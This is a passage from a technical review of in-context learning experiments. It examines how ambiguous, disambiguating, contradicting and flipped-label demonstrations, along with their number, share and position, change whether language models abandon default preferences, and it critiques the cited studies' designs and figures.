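The results for label words fit this idea. Some label words named a value of the feature, such as "government" and "fiction" for genre, or "be" and "do" for the verb that opens a question. With these labels, text-davinci-002's accuracy on the rival rose by 15 to 92 points in most pairings. The exceptions were final punctuation (2.5 points) and gender (4.9 points, an average that includes sexuality, which had "yes" and "no" as labels). For the verb that opens a question, the labels raised accuracy from 20.3% to 99.9%, while eight disambiguating examples raised it only to 31.1%.

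For other features, the researchers used "yes" and "no" after a short question such as "Negation?" or "Overlap?". Those labels raised accuracy by about 20 points at most and sometimes lowered it. "Yes" and "no" are also natural answers in the original tasks, which are to judge whether one sentence follows from another or to answer a question, so the labels may have steered the model back toward those tasks when the researchers wanted it to follow the other feature.

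### The same number of examples, different features

The results on MultiNLI, the inference dataset, show how much the effect of eight examples depends on the feature. These are text-davinci-002's accuracies on the rival to entailment:

| Rival to entailment | No change | Eight disambiguating examples | Label words | Instruction | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre (government or fiction) | 28.7% | 66.0% | 95.5% | 70.7% | 76.4% |
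| Genre (government or telephone) | 39.5% | 85.4% | 97.7% | 80.8% | 91.3% |
| Relative length | 27.3% | 40.1% | 22.8% | 34.1% | 53.8% |
| Vocabulary overlap | 39.2% | 51.9% | 36.0% | 35.4% | 42.3% |
| Negation words | 34.7% | 35.4% | 33.8% | 63.4% | 43.8% |

The examples increased how often the model followed genre by 37 to 46 points. They changed how often it followed negation by only 0.7 points, which is too small to separate from noise with three sets of demonstrations. The strength of the initial preference doesn't seem to explain this difference, since the model started out less inclined to follow government-or-fiction genre (28.7%) than negation (34.7%).

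Si and colleagues suggest that features like vocabulary overlap are harder for models to recognize. That may be right for overlap, where no change to the prompt raised accuracy much above 50%, but it can't fully explain the result for negation. When text-davinci-002 was instructed to look for negation words, its accuracy on them rose to 63.4%. The model could therefore recognize them at least some of the time, but the examples hadn't led it to use negation as the rule.

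The log-odds formula therefore needs a separate weight $w$ for each feature, rather than one for the whole model. For negation in text-davinci-002, that weight appears to have been close to zero. The weight also depends on the model, because the same kind of prompt raised davinci's accuracy on negation from 41.9% to 54.6%.

### Ambiguous and identifying pools

The Qwen experiment in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* compares prompts made entirely of one kind of example. The paper illustrates these kinds with countries and cities. "Japan, Tokyo" and "France, Paris" fit both "name the capital" and "name the largest city", while "Australia, Sydney" and "Turkey, Istanbul" fit only "name the largest city". For the United States, the two rules give Washington and New York, respectively.

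The experiment uses two retrieval tasks, naming the sport associated with a country and naming the person associated with a company. For each task, the researchers wrote ten ambiguous pairs and ten identifying pairs, and used the same test questions for both sets.

Tong, Zeng and Zhang first reported this experiment in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (March 2026). Their later paper, *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (October 2026), describes the same experiment in almost the same words and with identical numbers, so it is not a replication. The March paper explains the results by how sharply a model's error can change as the prompt changes, while the October paper explains them by how much evidence each example provides.

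| Task and model | Pool | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports, Qwen3-30B | Ambiguous | 12.2% | 15.1% | 16.4% |
| | Identifying | 17.6% | 41.0% | 55.9% |
| Sports, Qwen3-235B | Ambiguous | 26.5% | 26.7% | 20.2% |
| | Identifying | 42.1% | 54.2% | 60.2% |
| People, Qwen3-30B | Ambiguous | 73.5% | 77.5% | 82.0% |
| | Identifying | 90.8% | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| People, Qwen3-235B | Ambiguous | 71.3% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
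| | Identifying | 94.0% | 93.1% | 84.5% |

The gap between the pools grew with the number of examples only on the sports task, although both papers state that it generally grew. On that task, it went from 5 to 40 points for the smaller model and from 16 to 40 for the larger one. On the people task, it stayed at about 17 points for the smaller model and narrowed slightly, from 23 to 20, for the larger one. The smaller model had little room for a wider gap there, because it already got 91% right with two identifying examples. The larger model got worse with eight examples from either pool, which the theory doesn't predict.

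The sports results fit the Bayesian account well. Adding more ambiguous examples made little difference, while adding more identifying examples kept helping. But a prompt of eight examples contains most of a ten-pair pool, so the results depend heavily on which pairs the researchers wrote. Accuracy also depends on whether the model knows the right sport or person, so a wrong answer doesn't always mean it chose the wrong rule. And because no prompt mixed the two pools, the experiment doesn't show what happens when only some of the examples are identifying.

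### Does the number of disambiguating examples matter, or their share?

Si and colleagues tested only prompts in which none or half of the examples were disambiguating. Between these two conditions, text-davinci-002 went from 7.6% to 99.3% on the source of a review, but the crossover could have come at one disambiguating example or at seven. Their prompts always held sixteen examples, so the number and the share of disambiguating examples also rose together.

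In the log-odds formula, the number of disambiguating examples matters but their share of the prompt does not, since $k$ of them add $kw$ in a prompt of any length. A search of work from 2024 to 2026 found one experiment that varies the share in steps and the total separately. It is in an appendix to *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* and uses two-layer Transformers, which are much smaller than pretrained language models. The researchers trained them to work out from examples whether the rule was addition, subtraction or multiplication modulo 17 (the remainder after division by 17). The correct rule was always addition. The ambiguous example was 0 and 0 giving 0, which fits all three operations. The disambiguating examples used pairs of numbers for which the operations give three different results, and 5% of the outputs were wrong.

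The researchers set the chance that each example was identifying at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and used between 1 and 64 examples. They trained five models and tested each on 200 prompts per combination. Some combinations contain the same expected number of identifying examples at different shares, which makes it possible to compare the two directly. The table gives the models' error:

| Expected number of identifying examples | 25% share | 50% share | 100% share |
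|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45.2% | 43.8% | 34.7% |
| 4 | 28.7% | 25.3% | 18.3% |
| 8 | 13.2% | 10.7% | 6.3% |
| 16 | 4.8% | 2.9% | 1.4% |

The number of identifying examples affected the error more than their share of the prompt did. At a 25% share, raising the expected number from two to eight cut the error from 45.2% to 13.2%. With the expected number held at eight, raising the share from 25% to 100% cut the error only from 13.2% to 6.3%.

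The remaining effect of share is partly an artefact of random sampling. A 16-example prompt with a 25% share contains four identifying examples on average, but about 6% of such prompts contain one or none, which raises the average error. Roughly estimated from the results at 100%, this accounts for about 3 of the 10 points between 28.7% and 18.3%. Ambiguous examples seem to have slightly weakened the effect of identifying ones, which would explain the other 7. However, the models had rarely seen prompts like these, filled with the pair 0 and 0, which came up about once in 289 examples during training.

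These small models also used the examples much less efficiently than exact Bayesian inference, which leaves 4.1% of the probability on the wrong operations after a single identifying example. The trained models had an error of 49.9% after one such example and needed eight examples to bring it down to 6.3%. Training gave them no reason to favour any of the three operations, so the experiment shows how evidence accumulates from a neutral start, but not whether the same number of examples would overcome a default.

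### Fixing the number or fixing the share

Other studies have used parts of the design that would answer the question for larger models. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) put exactly one disambiguating example in prompts of 10, 50 and 100 examples, so the share of disambiguating examples fell from 10% to 1%. In one of their tasks, "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", so the rule could be to add two letters or to double the number of letters. An example in which "vvv" becomes "vvvvv" shows that the rule is to add two.

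This setup could test dilution directly, but Ye and colleagues used it to test whether attribution methods, which score how much each part of a prompt contributed to an answer, could find the decisive example. They therefore fine-tuned six models of 2 to 27 billion parameters to use that example, and left out the prompts that the models answered incorrectly. These steps removed the cases in which dilution made a model return to its default.

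Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, increased the number of examples while keeping the share that told the two rules apart fixed. They trained a Transformer with 80 million parameters to classify images of birds from labelled examples in its context. Waterbirds usually appeared against water and landbirds against land, but 10% of the examples broke this pattern, so a context of 512 examples contained about 50 exceptions. With ordinary training, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was essentially the same with 512 examples as with two, because the model had memorized the task during training and ignored the context.

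The researchers then shuffled the numbers representing each image, using a new order for every training sequence, so that the model could no longer memorize the task. It began to use its context, but a gap of about 5 points remained between the hardest combination and the common ones. On a harder version of the dataset, with a much easier background to detect, they got far better results by also changing the training questions. The contexts still contained 10% exceptions, but the birds the model had to classify appeared equally often against either background. So the effect of having 10% exceptions depended on how the researchers had trained the model. These models learned from images and had no language pretraining, so these figures don't carry over to language models.

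The position of an example in the prompt matters too. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) found that language models could pick up a shortcut, meaning a superficial cue that predicts the label, even when it appeared in only one example. The models favoured cues near the end of the prompt. If disambiguating examples work the same way, one of them could have a large effect as the last of a hundred examples but a small effect as the tenth. Adding ambiguous examples after the disambiguating ones would then make the disambiguating ones a smaller share of the prompt and also move them further from its end, so an experiment that did this couldn't separate the two effects.

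### What a test of both would look like

A decisive experiment would cross several totals with several numbers of disambiguating examples. Three prompts are enough to show the logic:

| Total examples | Disambiguating examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 25% |
| 64 | 4 | 6.25% |
| 64 | 16 | 25% |

If only the number of disambiguating examples matters, the two prompts with four of them should give the same feature accuracy. If only their share matters, the two prompts at 25% should match. The difference matters when a user keeps adding examples at the same share. A model that adds up evidence will eventually stop following its default, but one that averages the evidence over the whole prompt will not, because sixteen disambiguating examples in sixty-four give the same average as four in sixteen.

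Very high shares create a problem of their own when the labels are digits. Suppose the intended rule is "1 for films, 0 for restaurants" and every example is disambiguating. The prompt then contains only negative film reviews labelled 1 and positive restaurant reviews labelled 0, which also fit "1 for negative, 0 for positive". The prompt has become ambiguous again, this time between topic and reversed sentiment. In a prompt with $n$ examples, $k$ of them disambiguating, the evidence for the intended rule is

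$$k w \ \text{ against the default,} \qquad (n-k)\, w \ \text{ against the reversed default}$$

An even mixture is therefore the most informative prompt for a learner that doesn't know in advance what the labels mean. Even an ideal learner's curve could then rise and fall as the share of disambiguating examples goes from 0% to 100%. Si and colleagues happened to use an even mixture, so a badly chosen share doesn't explain why text-davinci-002 failed to adopt punctuation or negation.

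Besides crossing the two quantities, the experiment would need to use exact numbers of disambiguating examples instead of sampling them, and spread them evenly through the prompt. It would also need a control that replaces the ambiguous examples with unrelated text of the same length. If four disambiguating examples had less effect among sixty ambiguous ones than among the unrelated text, the ambiguous examples would be responsible. If both prompts weakened the effect equally, the cause would be the length of the prompt.

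## What happens when the examples contradict one another?

A contradicting example shifts the balance between two rules back towards the other rule, whereas an ambiguous example doesn't change it. Suppose a prompt contains sixteen reviews on which sentiment and topic disagree, and twelve of the labels follow sentiment while four follow topic. In the log-odds formula, each of the twelve adds $w$ in favour of sentiment and each of the four subtracts $w$, so together the examples add $8w$. If the four had been ambiguous, the examples would have added $12w$.

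With $k$ examples for a rule, $c$ examples against it and no ambiguous ones, the log-odds of that rule are

$$L_0 + (k-c)\,w \;=\; L_0 + n(1-2s)\,w$$

where $n$ is the total and $s$ is the share of contradicting examples. The share and the total now both matter, even to an ideal learner. If a quarter of the examples contradict the rule, a prompt of sixteen is worth eight examples and a prompt of sixty-four is worth thirty-two. If half of them do, the evidence cancels at any length and only the initial preference $L_0$ remains.

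Contradictory examples can also weaken the evidence from the examples they contradict. If twelve labels follow one rule and four follow another, a learner that estimates the error rate from the prompt would put it at about 25%, and each example would then favour its rule by only 3 to 1. If all sixteen labels agreed, the same learner would treat each one as much stronger evidence.

### Three possible responses

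The log-odds formula assumes that one rule produced all the labels and that the exceptions are mistakes. A learner that assumes this follows the majority. Another learner might assume that whoever wrote the prompt switches between two rules, and so expect the next label to follow each rule as often as the examples do. A third might keep to its default because its initial preference is too strong for the prompt to overcome or because it gives the examples almost no weight. The table shows how often each learner would follow a new rule that competes with its default.

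| Share of examples for the new rule | Follows the majority | Answers in proportion | Keeps to its default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | near 0% | 0% | near 0% |
| 25% | near 0% | 25% | near 0% |
| 50% | depends on $L_0$ | 50% | near 0% |
| 75% | near 100% | 75% | near 0% |
| 100% | near 100% | 100% | near 0% |

The first curve is a step, the second a straight line and the third flat. A default moves the step to the right of 50%. In a prompt of 32 examples, the earlier learner that started at 99 to 1 against the new rule would need 18 examples supporting that rule to favour it if each example shifted the odds by 9 to 1, and 22 if each shifted them by 3 to 2. A longer prompt makes the step steeper and brings it closer to 50%, but leaves the straight line unchanged.

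To tell the first two responses apart, an experimenter has to record the model's probabilities as well as its accuracy. If the model gives the new rule's label a probability equal to that rule's share of the examples, the label becomes the most probable one at 50%, and recording only the most probable label will show a step. A gradual accuracy curve doesn't prove that the model answers proportionally either, because different test inputs may switch at different shares, and their average will slope gently.

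### Flipping labels from 0% to 100%

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested models on six two-class tasks, including sentiment, entailment and hate speech. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations per class, or 32 in all, and each test input had its own set. They flipped the labels of a randomly chosen share of the demonstrations, from 0% to 100%, and left the labels of the test inputs unchanged. The models came from five families: OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex, and Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned version of PaLM.

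Because the test labels stay the same, a model that adopts the reversed meanings gets a low score. With every demonstration flipped, a perfect learner would score 0%. A less capable model would stay above 0% even if it fully adopted the reversed meanings, because it also makes ordinary mistakes. If it scores 80% with no labels flipped, complete reversal would take it to 20%. The accuracy of text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, about 84% of the way to the 9.7% expected from complete reversal.

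A score well below 50% is strong evidence that a model has picked up the reversed rule, because guessing would score near 50%. A score near 50% is as hard to interpret here as in the tests with two features. Because these curves average over tasks, such a score could also mean that a model reversed its answers on three tasks and kept them on the other three. With 100 test inputs per task, the standard error of an average near 50% is about 2 points, so a score of 48% would be very weak evidence of reversal.

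The small models' accuracy stayed fairly flat as the share of flipped labels rose, and often did not fall below 50% even when every label was flipped. The large models' accuracy fell far below 50%, to as low as 31% for PaLM. GPT-3 models dropped to about 50% but not clearly below, and Flan-PaLM models did not fall below 50% at any size. Instruction tuning therefore appears to have made it harder for examples to override the labels' ordinary meanings, at least in the PaLM family.

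Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override ordinary meanings emerges with scale. The PaLM results support this best, because those models differ only in size. Elsewhere the argument is partly circular, because the researchers count davinci, which has 175 billion parameters, as "small" on the grounds that it behaved like the smaller GPT-3 models. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth dispute the claim that small models do not change their predictions when labels are flipped. Their tests showed changes in small models too, and they argue that accuracy can hide changes in the underlying probabilities.

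### Why might larger models respond more?

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, repeated the experiment on openly available Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They used five two-class tasks, with 1,000 test prompts per task, five random seeds and 16 demonstrations, half as many as Wei and colleagues used. Again, larger models did better with correct labels and lost more accuracy as the share of flipped labels rose, while small models' accuracy stayed flat and was seldom worse than guessing. The pattern held for both base and chat models, and was similar or stronger in the base models.

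Their explanation is that a small model has room for only the most important features of its input, while a large model also picks up minor ones, and noise along with them. They prove a version of this for a very simple transformer that learns linear regression from examples. The size of the model is a number $r$, the number of feature directions it can use. After training, the best model of size $r$ keeps the $r$ directions in which the inputs vary most and ignores the rest. Given $M$ examples in a prompt, its expected squared error is approximately

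$$\|\xi\|^2 + \frac{1}{M}\Big[(r+1)\|s\|^2 + r\|\xi\|^2 + r\sigma^2\Big]$$

Here $s$ is the part of the true rule that depends on features the model covers, $\xi$ is the part that depends on features it ignores, and $\sigma^2$ is the amount of random noise in the labels. The norms weight each feature by how much it varies. A larger $r$ shrinks the first term, because fewer relevant features are left out, but increases the noise term $r\sigma^2/M$. If the smaller model already covers everything relevant, a larger one of size $r'$ is worse by about

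$$\frac{r'-r}{M}\left(\|s\|^2+\sigma^2\right)$$

The large model's disadvantage therefore grows with label noise and shrinks as the prompt includes more examples. Going from 16 to 64 examples would cut it to a quarter of its size.

A second proof uses a two-layer network and labels that depend on a pair of hidden features. Size now means the number of attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the input. If two of eight features matter, a network just big enough for those two takes in half as much noise as one that covers all eight.

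This theory can explain why a random mixture of right and wrong labels leads large models to make mistakes, but not why they reverse their answers when every label is flipped. The theory assumes random label noise with an average of zero, whereas fully flipped labels consistently follow the reverse of the usual rule. The regression model also has no default to overcome, because every rule is exactly as common in its training as its reverse. A regression model of any size would therefore follow a fully reversed prompt as readily as an ordinary one.

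Shi and colleagues also measured attention inside real models. They added an irrelevant sentence to each review and looked at the final layer on 100 prompts. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 attended mostly to the review, whereas the 70-billion-parameter version attended to both the review and the added sentence. This is consistent with large models covering more features, though attention to a sentence does not show that the sentence affected the answer.

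### Prompts that mix several tasks

The flipped-label experiments allowed only two answers and measured only accuracy. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2024) measured probabilities and used prompts in which each rule gives a different answer. One set of tasks mixed addition in digits with addition in English, French and Spanish words. In another, each example paired a country's name with its capital, its continent or the name in capital letters. Each prompt contained 20 examples of each task, 60 or 80 in total, in random order. The researchers ran 100 prompts for each of four sets of tasks on GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B.

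In every set, all three models gave substantial probability to the answers of at least two tasks, but not in equal shares, although the examples were evenly split. In one addition prompt, Llama-3 70B gave the four correct answers 52%, 13%, 11% and 22%, when matching the mix would have meant 25% each. Llama generally gave more probability to digits, and Qwen to English words. GPT-3.5 showed no strong bias in the addition prompts but a strong bias towards capitals in the country prompts.

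Some of this unevenness comes from the models' ability to do the tasks. When the tasks were to give the first or last letter of a word, all three models put almost no probability on the last letter. They may have been unable to find it reliably, in which case their low score doesn't show how they weighed the examples.

An even mixture also can't distinguish proportional answering from a return to the default. Under the log-odds formula, equal numbers of examples for each task cancel out, so a learner that follows the majority would be left with its initial preferences, which could well be 52%, 13%, 11% and 22%. Unequal mixtures separate the two. Xiong and colleagues tested three mixtures on Qwen-1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using 60 examples of six operations on a two-digit number, such as adding one, doubling or squaring:

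| Mixture | Examples of each operation |
|---|---|
| Even | 10 of each |
| One dominant | 30 of "add one", 6 of each other |
| Alternating | 15 of three operations, 5 of the other three |

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match, measured how far the model's probabilities were from the mix of examples. For the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models it was small and nearly the same for all three mixtures, so these models tracked an uneven mix about as closely as an even one. A model that followed the majority would have given nearly all the probability to "add one" on the second mixture, because "add one" leads each rival there by 24 examples.

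When the researchers varied the proportion of two copying tasks or two translation tasks, Llama-3 8B's probabilities similarly rose and fell with the proportion. The same happened in a small model, with about 86 million parameters, that they trained from scratch to return a particular character from a string of eight. Each of its training prompts contained examples of only one task. Yet when half the examples in a prompt returned the second character and half returned the sixth, the model gave each answer a probability of about 50%. Exact Bayesian inference does not determine an answer in this case, because a mixed prompt was impossible under every task the model had learned.

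One possible mechanism is averaging. Earlier work had found that models represent the task in a prompt as a vector (a list of numbers) at an intermediate layer. In Llama-3 8B, the vector for a mixed prompt lay between the vectors for its individual tasks, at a position that depended on the mix. When the researchers inserted a weighted average of two such vectors into the model, it gave some probability to both tasks, but it gave more probability to irrelevant answers than it did with a real mixed prompt. Averaging is therefore probably only part of the explanation.

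The larger models' behaviour is thus closest to the proportional line, tilted towards whichever task each model prefers. A simple way to write such a curve, for a new rule with share $p$ of the examples, is

$$P(\text{new rule}) = \frac{p}{p + b(1-p)}$$

where $b$ is the strength of the default. If $b = 3$, an even mix gives the new rule 25%, and it draws level only when it has three quarters of the examples. As with the straight line, the length of the prompt makes no difference.

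Users would not normally see any of this, because the model has to write one answer. Xiong and colleagues note that after the model writes the first token, it tends to stick to a single task.

### One conflicting example among four

A model that answers in proportion to its examples is wrong fairly often even when most of them agree. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) tests the simplest case, in which one demonstration follows a different rule from all the others. In the main task, a question mark stands for plus, minus or times, and the model must work out which and apply it to a new pair of numbers. For example, if "8 ? 6" gives 14 and "3 ? 5" gives 8, the operator is plus. In a second task, the model must learn which colour an invented word stands for.

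The four models, from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Without examples they scored little better than chance, so they had no strong default in either task. With four consistent examples they answered 82% to 99% of the questions correctly. The researchers then corrupted one example at each position in turn, in prompts of up to eight examples.

Accuracy fell by 16 points on average and by as much as 58. A model that followed the majority would have lost no accuracy, because examples of the correct rule outnumbered the others by at least three to one. Accuracy fell even in prompts of eight examples, where the ratio was seven to one. If an otherwise perfect model followed each rule in proportion to its share of the examples, it would lose 25 points with one contradictory example in four, 17 with one in six and 12.5 with one in eight. Those losses average 18 points,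 close to the observed 16, but the observed loss varied widely between positions, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

When corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one on the operator task, the wrong answer matched the conflicting operator 81% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B. Because the task has only three operators, a model that picked one of the two wrong ones at random would already match the conflicting operator half the time, but both rates are well above that.

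Jiao and colleagues also asked the models to name the operator and decoded the probabilities at each layer. In the last layer shown for one model, when one demonstration in four conflicted with the rest, the probability of the correct operator fell from 53% to 39% and that of the conflicting operator rose from zero to 22%. The conflicting operator had a quarter of the demonstrations but received 36% of the two operators' combined probability.

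Both operators were detectable in the models' early and middle layers, but a preference for one appeared only near the final layer. Switching off five to ten of the attention heads that responded most to the conflict improved accuracy by up to 11% in relative terms, but by less than 2% for Qwen3-4B. Those heads therefore contribute to the errors, but account for only a small part of them in at least one model.

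### Nominal and effective shares

One demonstration in four had the influence of more than a third in that example. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, give this gap a name. The nominal share is the proportion of examples that someone has altered, and the effective share is the proportion of the model's evidence that comes from them. If the model gives example $i$ a weight $w_i$, and the weights add up to 1, then

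$$\text{effective share} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{altered}} w_i$$

The nominal and effective shares are equal when every example has the same weight. If eight of 32 examples are altered and each counts three times as much as an unaltered one, the altered examples have a nominal share of 25% and an effective share of 50%. The weights stand for influence in general, and the researchers did not measure them in the model, so an effective share is a proposed explanation of a result until someone measures it separately.

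In their experiments, unlike the others, every label stays correct. They rewrote film reviews to change the sentiment, and changed the labels to match. For example, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" is positive, and changing "can" to "can't" makes it negative. Each prompt had 32 examples and an instruction to do sentiment analysis, and the test reviews were unaltered. The table shows accuracy for five of the fifteen models, averaged over 100 random draws.

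| Share of altered examples | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Gemma-4-2B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100.0% | 98.9% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| 25% | 98.5% | 98.4% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| 50% | 95.0% | 96.6% | 100.0% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| 75% | 80.3% | 90.9% | 100.0% | 95.9% | 99.7% |
| 100% | 56.9% | 66.0% | 100.0% | 83.2% | 99.4% |

Accuracy falls most when few or no ordinary reviews are left. Ambiguity may explain this. If every example is a negated sentence, the labels fit both "give the sentiment" and "give the opposite of what the sentiment word suggests". An ordinary review fits only the first rule. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 57% to 80% with eight ordinary reviews in the prompt, and to 95% with sixteen. But the same model still scored 85.6% when all 32 reviews were replaced with neutral factual sentences instead of negated ones, so the loss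 of useful reviews explains only part of the drop.

Larger models responded more to flipped labels, but smaller ones were generally more affected by the altered reviews. The two findings are compatible if larger models are better at working out which rule the labels follow. That ability lowers their score when the labels are flipped, because the labels then follow a different rule, but protects it when the reviews are altered, because the labels still all fit sentiment. The result for altered reviews is harder to reconcile with the idea that every kind of noise distracts larger models more easily.

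### The order of the examples

An example's position is one reason the effective share can differ from the nominal one. Kossen and colleagues tested this by changing the labelling rule within the prompt. In one version, the first $N$ examples had ordinary labels and the next $N$ had flipped ones. A second version reversed the order, and a third alternated between the two after every example. After $2N$ examples, each prompt contained $N$ labels of each kind, so a learner that weighted every example equally would make the same predictions in all three.

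The researchers ran 500 repetitions on models from the Llama, Llama-2 and Falcon families, using tasks on which the models could learn flipped labels well. Predictions began to shift as soon as the rule changed. After $2N$ examples, models leaned towards whichever labels came last, flipped or ordinary, so the examples nearest the test input had counted for more. The difference between the two orders was significant in almost every combination of task and model.

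If each example counted 90% as much as the one after it, then in a prompt with 16 ordinary labels followed by 16 flipped ones, the flipped half would carry 84% of the weight. The 90% figure is only an illustration, since Kossen and colleagues did not estimate one.

Jiao and colleagues also found that the same corruption did more harm at some positions than at others. The favoured position isn't always the last, though. Qiu and colleagues placed their altered reviews in a block at the start, middle or end of the prompt, or scattered them at random. These are the accuracies with 24 of 32 examples altered:

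| Position of altered examples | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.2% | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Start | 81.1% | 83.4% | 89.8% |
| Middle | 74.8% | 95.9% | 93.5% |
| End | 77.6% | 97.1% | 95.4% |

Qiu and colleagues cite Llama-2-7B as evidence that small models are especially sensitive to the end of the prompt. That model did worse when the altered reviews were at the end than when they were scattered, but with 24 altered reviews it did worst when they were in the middle. The other two models did worst when the altered reviews were at the start. Some of these differences may also be due to which reviews were drawn, since Llama-2-7B scored 88.2% here with 24 altered reviews at random positions but 80.3% in the main experiment with the same number.

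A dose-response curve measured with a fixed order therefore combines the effect of the share of contradicting examples with the effect of their position. Suppose a learner has no initial preference and the same 10% discount per example, and an experimenter replaces examples in a prompt of 32 with contradicting ones. If the experimenter started with the examples nearest the test input, the learner would switch rules after seven replacements, or 22% of the prompt. If the experimenter started from the beginning of the prompt, the switch would take 26 replacements, or 81%. The same learner would seem easy to switch to someone who saw only the first curve and hard to switch to someone who saw only the second.

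Shuffling the examples removes this bias from the average but changes the shape of the curve. Near an even mix, the flipped labels will fall in influential positions in some prompts and not in others. A model that always follows the weighted majority would then switch in only some prompts, so its average curve would slope gently, as if it answered in proportion to the share of flipped labels. Wei and colleagues flipped labels at random and used new demonstrations for every test input, so their curves average over position. A fuller design would keep the share constant, move the contradicting examples through every part of the prompt, and plot a separate curve for each position.

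## Why do a few dozen examples often fail to reverse a learned preference?

Many models keep some or all of their default preference after 32 examples of a new rule, even though weak evidence should add up quickly when every example supports that rule. If each example favours the new rule by only 3 to 2, all 32 together favour it by about 430,000 to 1. Some models do reverse after that many, as text-davinci-002 largely did in Wei and colleagues' tests.

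A few dozen examples may fail because models ignore the labels in their prompts. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) argued for something close to this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They replaced the labels in the demonstrations with random ones, and performance dropped only marginally. They concluded that demonstrations help by showing the possible labels, what the inputs look like and how to format an answer, not by teaching models which inputs go with which labels.

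### Why random labels seemed harmless

Random labels are a weak test of this claim because, on average, they favour neither the ordinary meanings nor the reversed ones. A learner that starts at 99 to 1 in favour of the ordinary meanings, and treats each label as 3-to-2 evidence, will switch only if the reversed labels outnumber the ordinary ones by at least twelve. With two equally common labels, that happens in about 0.2% of prompts with 16 examples, so random labels would rarely make this learner switch even though it uses all of them. With 140 examples, it happens in about 18% of prompts.

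Kossen and colleagues give four reasons why Min and colleagues' finding that random labels do little harm was misleading. One is that Min and colleagues used 16 examples, and Kossen and colleagues found that random labels do more harm in longer prompts. Another is that GPT-3 was the only model tested with more than 20 billion parameters, and larger models react more to random labels. A third is that on some tasks the models may have scored close to chance even with correct labels, so they would have had little accuracy to lose.

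The fourth reason is that Min and colleagues did not look at the models' probabilities. When Kossen and colleagues randomized a fifth of the labels on film reviews, LLaMA-2-70B gave clearly less probability to the right answers, but its accuracy stayed roughly constant until three fifths were random. At that point only about 30% of the labels were wrong, because a random label is right about half the time on this task.

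LLaMA-2-70B's accuracy on film reviews fell by 35 points when every label in the prompt was random and the prompt was as long as the model allowed. Falcon-7B's accuracy fell by only 7 points, but its probabilities also got significantly worse. These averages over 500 random sets of examples rule out the idea that models generally ignore labels.

The researchers also tested models on a task that could not have appeared in any training data. They took 109 private messages between two of themselves and asked the models to identify each message's author from examples. Every model except Falcon-7B-Instruct did better than chance. When the researchers swapped the two names in the labels, the accuracy of the LLaMA-2 models hardly changed. These models could therefore learn a mapping and its reverse about equally well when training had given them little preference for either.

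### Flipped labels up to the input limit

In their main test of whether examples can reverse a default, Kossen and colleagues flipped the label of every demonstration. They scored answers against the flipped labels, so a high score means the model adopted the new meanings. On tasks with more than two labels, they rotated the labels, so that world news became "sports", sports became "business", and so on.

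They measured performance at every number of examples, from none up to the most that would fit in the prompt. LLaMA-2 could fit 140 film reviews but only 28 examples of one entailment task. The older LLaMA models and the Falcon models accept half as much text, so they could fit only 13 to 67 examples, depending on the task.

In the cases the researchers highlight, accuracy on the flipped labels rose above chance and then levelled off, and predictions were less certain than with ordinary labels. The table shows how many points lower the LLaMA-2 models scored with flipped labels than with ordinary ones when the prompt was full. Each figure is an average over 100 runs, with a standard error of 1 to 7 points.

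| Task | Examples | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaMA-2 13B | LLaMA-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 140 | 34 | 14 | 2 |
| Subjective or objective sentence | 79 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| Hate speech | 76 | 26 | 18 | 0 |
| Financial sentiment (three labels) | 73 | 15 | 12 | 13 |
| News topic (four labels) | 45 | 47 | 37 | 51 |

The largest model reversed almost completely on the three tasks with two labels but fell 51 points short on news topics, where the gap was at least 37 points for all ten models tested. This may be partly because the rotation requires the model to learn four new pairings, and the prompt has room for only about eleven examples of each.

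Other models were further from reversing. After 67 film reviews with flipped labels, Falcon-7B-Instruct scored 63 points lower than it did with ordinary labels, so its accuracy on the flipped labels was at most 37%. It was still mostly following the labels' ordinary meanings. The gap between ordinary and flipped labels was larger for the instruction-tuned version of Falcon-40B than for the base version on seven of the nine tasks, in line with Wei and colleagues' results for PaLM.

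The researchers also replaced "negative" and "positive" with the letters A and B. Models learned the two assignments of letters about equally fast. They learned both more slowly than the ordinary labels but faster than the flipped ones. The log-odds formula predicts this order because models start with a preference for the ordinary labels, almost no preference for either assignment of letters, and a preference against the flipped labels.

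Kossen and colleagues conclude that what a model learned about labels in pretraining has a lasting effect that examples in a prompt cannot overcome. For LLaMA-2-70B, the evidence for this is mostly a drop in the model's confidence. On film reviews, its average log-likelihood was 0.08 lower with flipped labels, so it typically gave the right label about 8% less probability in relative terms. A user who saw only the answers would notice almost no difference. On news topics, the drop was 0.90, or about 59% less probability, and the answers changed too.

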